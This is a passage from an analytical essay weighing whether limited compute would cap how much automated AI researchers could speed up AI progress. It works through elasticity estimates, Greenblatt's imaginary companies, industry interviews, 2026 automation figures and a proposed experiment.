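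AI systems doing research could also think faster than people, which would avoid some duplicated work. Ten people working side by side may all try the same idea, whereas one person working ten times as fast can learn from each attempt before making the next. But faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment, and training a leading model can take three months or more.

Copies of one AI system could pool what they learn. In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one commenter imagined a field that needs 1,000 experiments to advance by one step. A human expert might see ten of them first-hand, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000. Another commenter replied that human colleagues already pass on much of what they know. Copies may also share blind spots, so they could lose more to duplicated work than human researchers do.

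The last difference is that AI researchers could create more of themselves, which Galaxy Zoo's volunteers could not do. If AI researchers halve the compute that each copy needs, they can run twice as many copies.

### From threefold to tenfold

Davidson argues that threefold speed-ups from mild influxes of labour make a tenfold speed-up more plausible. This inference is sound in one respect, because even one such threefold speed-up would refute the view that extra labour can never do more than double a field's pace.

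How far a threefold gain supports a tenfold one depends on the labour behind it. The table shows what 5,000 times the labour would achieve in the same field, first with a constant labour elasticity and then with the CES formula, using equal weights and the value of ρ that fits the threefold gain:

| Labour that produced the threefold gain | Pace with constant elasticity | Pace with CES formula | Ceiling |
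|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 71 | 71 | none |
| 20 times | 23 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 100 times | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

If the threefold gain took more than about 16 times the labour, the formula implies a maximum speedup of less than tenfold, however many AI researchers are added.

Theoretical computer science is the only measured case that comes close to a threefold gain from a mild influx. It had no second input that could run short, so it provides no evidence about a ceiling. Coding agents met a bottleneck, and their labour elasticity was about 0.25. Even if that elasticity stayed constant, 5,000 times the labour would make progress only about eight times as fast.

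### The case against a low ceiling

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these estimates imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the present pace. For example, Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing whose result corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6 times the present pace.

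Davidson argues that these estimates overstate how much a shortage of compute would slow progress. They measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research could also become cleverer. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if everyone were as good as the best employee at their company instead of the median one. He also points out that many improvements, such as better prompts or better software for letting a model use tools, need no large experiments. With abundant labour, a company could design each experiment more carefully, remove subtle bugs and stop a run as soon as the answer was clear.

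He concluded that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI systems could raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. But he reached his range for ρ partly by judging that a ceiling below 10 was implausible and one below 30 rather implausible. To the extent that the range depends on that judgement, it cannot be used as evidence against a low ceiling.

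His most important argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the second input is not really fixed.

Defenders of the bottleneck reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. A company with ten times as much compute as its largest run uses can run 1,000 experiments at 1 per cent of that size. If its total compute and its largest run both grow 1,000-fold, it can still run only 1,000 such experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they improve the experiments and the largest run equally.

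Davidson answers that such experiments have become rarer over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithms kept improving. But the number of researchers rose over the same period and may have made up for the loss. He also notes that OpenAI predicted the performance of one of its GPT models from runs that used 10,000 times less compute. However, predicting how well a known method will do at a larger scale is easier than discovering a method that works only at that scale.

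A reader of the essay argued from history against low values of ρ. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew many researchers to deep learning in 2012, compute for experiments rose about 100-million-fold, while labour rose only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were in balance in 2012, ρ is −0.4 and labour grew 1,000-fold, research would now be so short of people that 10 per cent more compute would speed it up by only 0.1 per cent. Companies would be unlikely to spend so much on chips if that were true.

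Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple formula. The objection is weaker if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed far less than compute. The outcome of the dispute therefore depends mainly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle the matter with data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is related to ρ by

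ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that there is no ceiling. If it is below 1, there is one.

Their method estimates how well compute and staff substitute for each other from how companies responded when compute became much cheaper relative to staff. The two are good substitutes if companies bought much more compute per employee, and complements if companies kept the proportions nearly fixed.

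The first version of the model uses the amount of compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that compute per employee rises about sixfold each time the relative price of compute halves. The second version uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which became more expensive as the largest training runs grew, and gives a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

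If the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not change the answer, but it changes it completely. The second version describes experiments more realistically but relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, as a press report had said of OpenAI in 2024. The same training figures therefore appear on both sides of the second equation and cancel out, so the estimate depends only on how staff numbers changed.

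The ratio is also in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent, which makes the ratio nine rather than a third. Neither value of σ would change if the ratio was nine throughout the decade, because the method only uses changes over time, but both could be wrong if it shifted.

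The choice matters because, as Whitfill and Wu show, when σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, AI systems that improve their own algorithms can keep accelerating only if a constant staff of human researchers could have done so too, which they find implausible. Their results leave the question open, and a sample of four companies could hardly have settled it.

### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt asks readers to start from a question about less labour instead of more. He imagines three companies with the same total compute, ten million years of work by an H100 (an Nvidia chip):

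| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median | today's mixture | the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects it to bring at least a tenfold gain, and his best guess is about twentyfold. He gave AutomatedCorp a larger increase in staff to allow for duplicated work. Five times the staff with a λ of 0.7 and 50 times the staff with a λ of 0.3 both give roughly a threefold gain.

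The argument requires that adding labour speeds a company up about as much as removing labour slows it down. With the CES formula, it doesn't. If ρ is −0.4 and a company starts with its inputs in balance, losing 97 per cent of its labour makes it ten times slower, but multiplying its labour by the same factor, about 32, makes it only 3.2 times faster. A reader can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be extremely slow and still doubt that AutomatedCorp would be extremely fast.

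Greenblatt replies that it would be a strange coincidence if returns fell off just at the level of today's researchers. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than we do and had only median talent could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that researchers like ours would barely speed up progress.

In the comments on his essay, Davidson suggested a way to tell the two situations apart. Slow aliens could not use all the chips they had, so they would not ask for more. Human researchers do ask for more compute, which suggests that compute already limits them. But he admitted that even the aliens could use extra chips, for instance to run automated searches through many possible designs. He thought examples like Greenblatt's were probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version of the bottleneck.

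### Estimates from inside the industry

Five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a similar scenario in March 2024. The research organisation Forethought published their answers a year later as *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They imagined 30 AI copies replacing each employee and thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply labour by 900, while compute kept growing at its recent rate.

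The five researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. This implies a labour elasticity of between 0.10 and 0.44, or, with equal weights, a ρ of between about −1 and −0.07. Their guesses vary about as much as the published estimates do.

Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labour would not help enormously. Others pointed out that small experiments take longer to program than to run, and AI could shorten the programming. But some techniques only help larger models. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

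Forethought found the five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fast progress. They also answered before anyone had used modern coding agents, so the interviews record insiders' opinions at the time, not measurements.

Until AI systems can do the whole job, human labour is another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), say that extra compute for running AI researchers becomes less valuable if human labour doesn't keep pace. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and can't do it faster, research can become at most ten times as fast.

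The best reply to Jones's objection is that the share of tasks only people can do may not stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both making AI researchers cheaper to run and reducing that share. If the share fell from a tenth to a twentieth, the limit would rise from 10 to 20. But the model excludes compute for experiments by design, so it does not address the objection about compute.

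### Machine learning since 2012

Machine learning has had a large influx of researchers since AlexNet, and it needs the same inputs as the research that AI systems would take over. It would be the best precedent, except that its labour and compute grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year in recent years, while computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by about two-thirds each year.

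Labour and compute have grown at such similar rates that their effects are nearly impossible to separate. Suppose both triple every year, and research effort triples as a result. Labour might account for all of the increase, or each input might account for half, and both explanations would fit the record perfectly. But if labour then rose tenfold while compute stayed fixed, research effort would rise tenfold under the first explanation and only 3.2-fold under the second.

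Compute may also determine which algorithms are worth having. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains only when a company has a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Much of what looks like progress in ideas may therefore have depended on bigger computers. But researchers knew that bigger computers were coming, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that suited small ones.

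### Returns to research effort

If AI systems took over all AI research, the most important number would be the return to research effort, r, which is how many times algorithms double in efficiency each time research effort doubles. In the research equation, r equals λ/(1−φ).

In his talk, Davidson used an example to explain why it matters whether r is above or below 1. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and they double the efficiency of its own software, so two copies can run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish it in two months, and progress accelerates even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows. If it takes six, twice as many as before, they need three months again and the pace stays the same, which corresponds to an r of 1.

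*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews methods for estimating such returns. Whitfill and Wu conclude from it that r could be above 1, but that the evidence is imperfect and varies between fields. A later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues rely on, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1.

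Chan and colleagues used the averages of these estimates to calculate how progress would speed up after full automation. Algorithms now double in efficiency about every 4.5 months, and each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. The calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump in labour, so this speed-up comes entirely from the feedback loop.

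The calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Economists usually assume a value of 1 or less, to allow for duplicated work. If r stayed the same but λ were 0.75, the tenfold speed-up would take about 30 months instead of 17.

A λ this high may also be a sign that the estimates credit researchers with gains that came from compute, a bias Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If labour and compute grew equally fast and each accounts for half the gains, the return to labour alone is half the published figure. The range then falls from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, and progress would slow down after automation instead of accelerating.

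Other errors could push r the other way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training. They also count a more capable system only as a larger number of ordinary researchers, although a great researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. The estimates are compatible with an explosion, but they come from a period when compute was growing fast, so they are a poor guide to a period when it isn't.

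### Open-source developers

The reader who proposed the first historical cases to Davidson also pointed to open-source and academic work on language models. This work has thousands of times more contributors than the leading companies but trails them, presumably because it lacks compute. Davidson did not address this in the reply, although it was the reader's only example about AI.

Suppose these developers had 1,000 times the companies' labour and a hundredth of their compute. They would advance at about three times the companies' pace if ρ were 0, a fifth of it if ρ were −0.2, and less than a seventeenth if ρ were −0.4. If these labour and compute figures were right, the developers' slower progress would be good evidence for a compute bottleneck.

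But the labour figure is almost certainly too high. A thousand times the staff of a company with 4,000 researchers is four million people, and most contributors to open projects do very little. Galaxy Zoo's 100,000 volunteers did the work of 44 full-time people. If open-source developers supply only ten times the companies' labour, a hundredth of the compute would leave them behind even if ρ were 0.

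Open models can also trail closed ones without advancing more slowly. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis that, according to its title, puts open models four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap is stable, both groups are advancing at the same pace. But the gap tells us little about volunteers, because companies with their own large computing clusters, such as DeepSeek, train many of the best open models. Open developers can also copy methods that the leading companies discovered at great expense. The comparison suggests that large numbers of people don't make up for a lack of compute, but we can't use it to measure the trade-off between the two.

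### What companies and economists measured in 2026

Anthropic's own figures show rapid automation. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic says AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also says that the share of its AI research and development "led" by Claude, meaning done with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work.

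Even taken at face value, the 26 per cent figure implies a modest speed-up. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if Claude also helped with the other 74 per cent, or took on projects that nobody would otherwise start.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the share must have started at 1 per cent or less. This figure, also self-reported, measures how much AI labour the company used, not what that labour achieved.

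Cunningham and colleagues asked whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measured AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Raising algorithmic efficiency about 2.7-fold adds about 6.5 points to the index. They assumed that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. Each point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15 per cent, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

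They estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent to productivity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff said in a survey that a recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. They say the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

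The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold gain is overstated. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point. These are also self-reports, and developers in METR's earlier trial believed AI had helped them when it had slowed them down. If research depends on compute as well as staff, research effort also rises by less than the gain in staff speed.

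However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, those points added 17 per cent each, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. With that figure, and research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their own estimate of 9 per cent. Their conclusion that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way is reasonable, but it depends on a growth rate that experts estimate at anywhere from threefold to tenfold a year.

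### A direct test

AI companies could measure the effect of extra labour without relying on history. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI agents in place of extra people to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

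Answers about a doubling of labour would be weak evidence about a ceiling, because the CES predictions for different values of ρ barely differ at that point. With AI agents, a company could give some teams a hundred times the labour and keep their compute for experiments fixed. Those teams should progress about ten times as fast if ρ is 0 and 3.9 times as fast if it is −0.4, a difference large enough to detect. Agents with poor research judgement might do badly for reasons unrelated to compute, so the company would need to repeat the test as its models improved.
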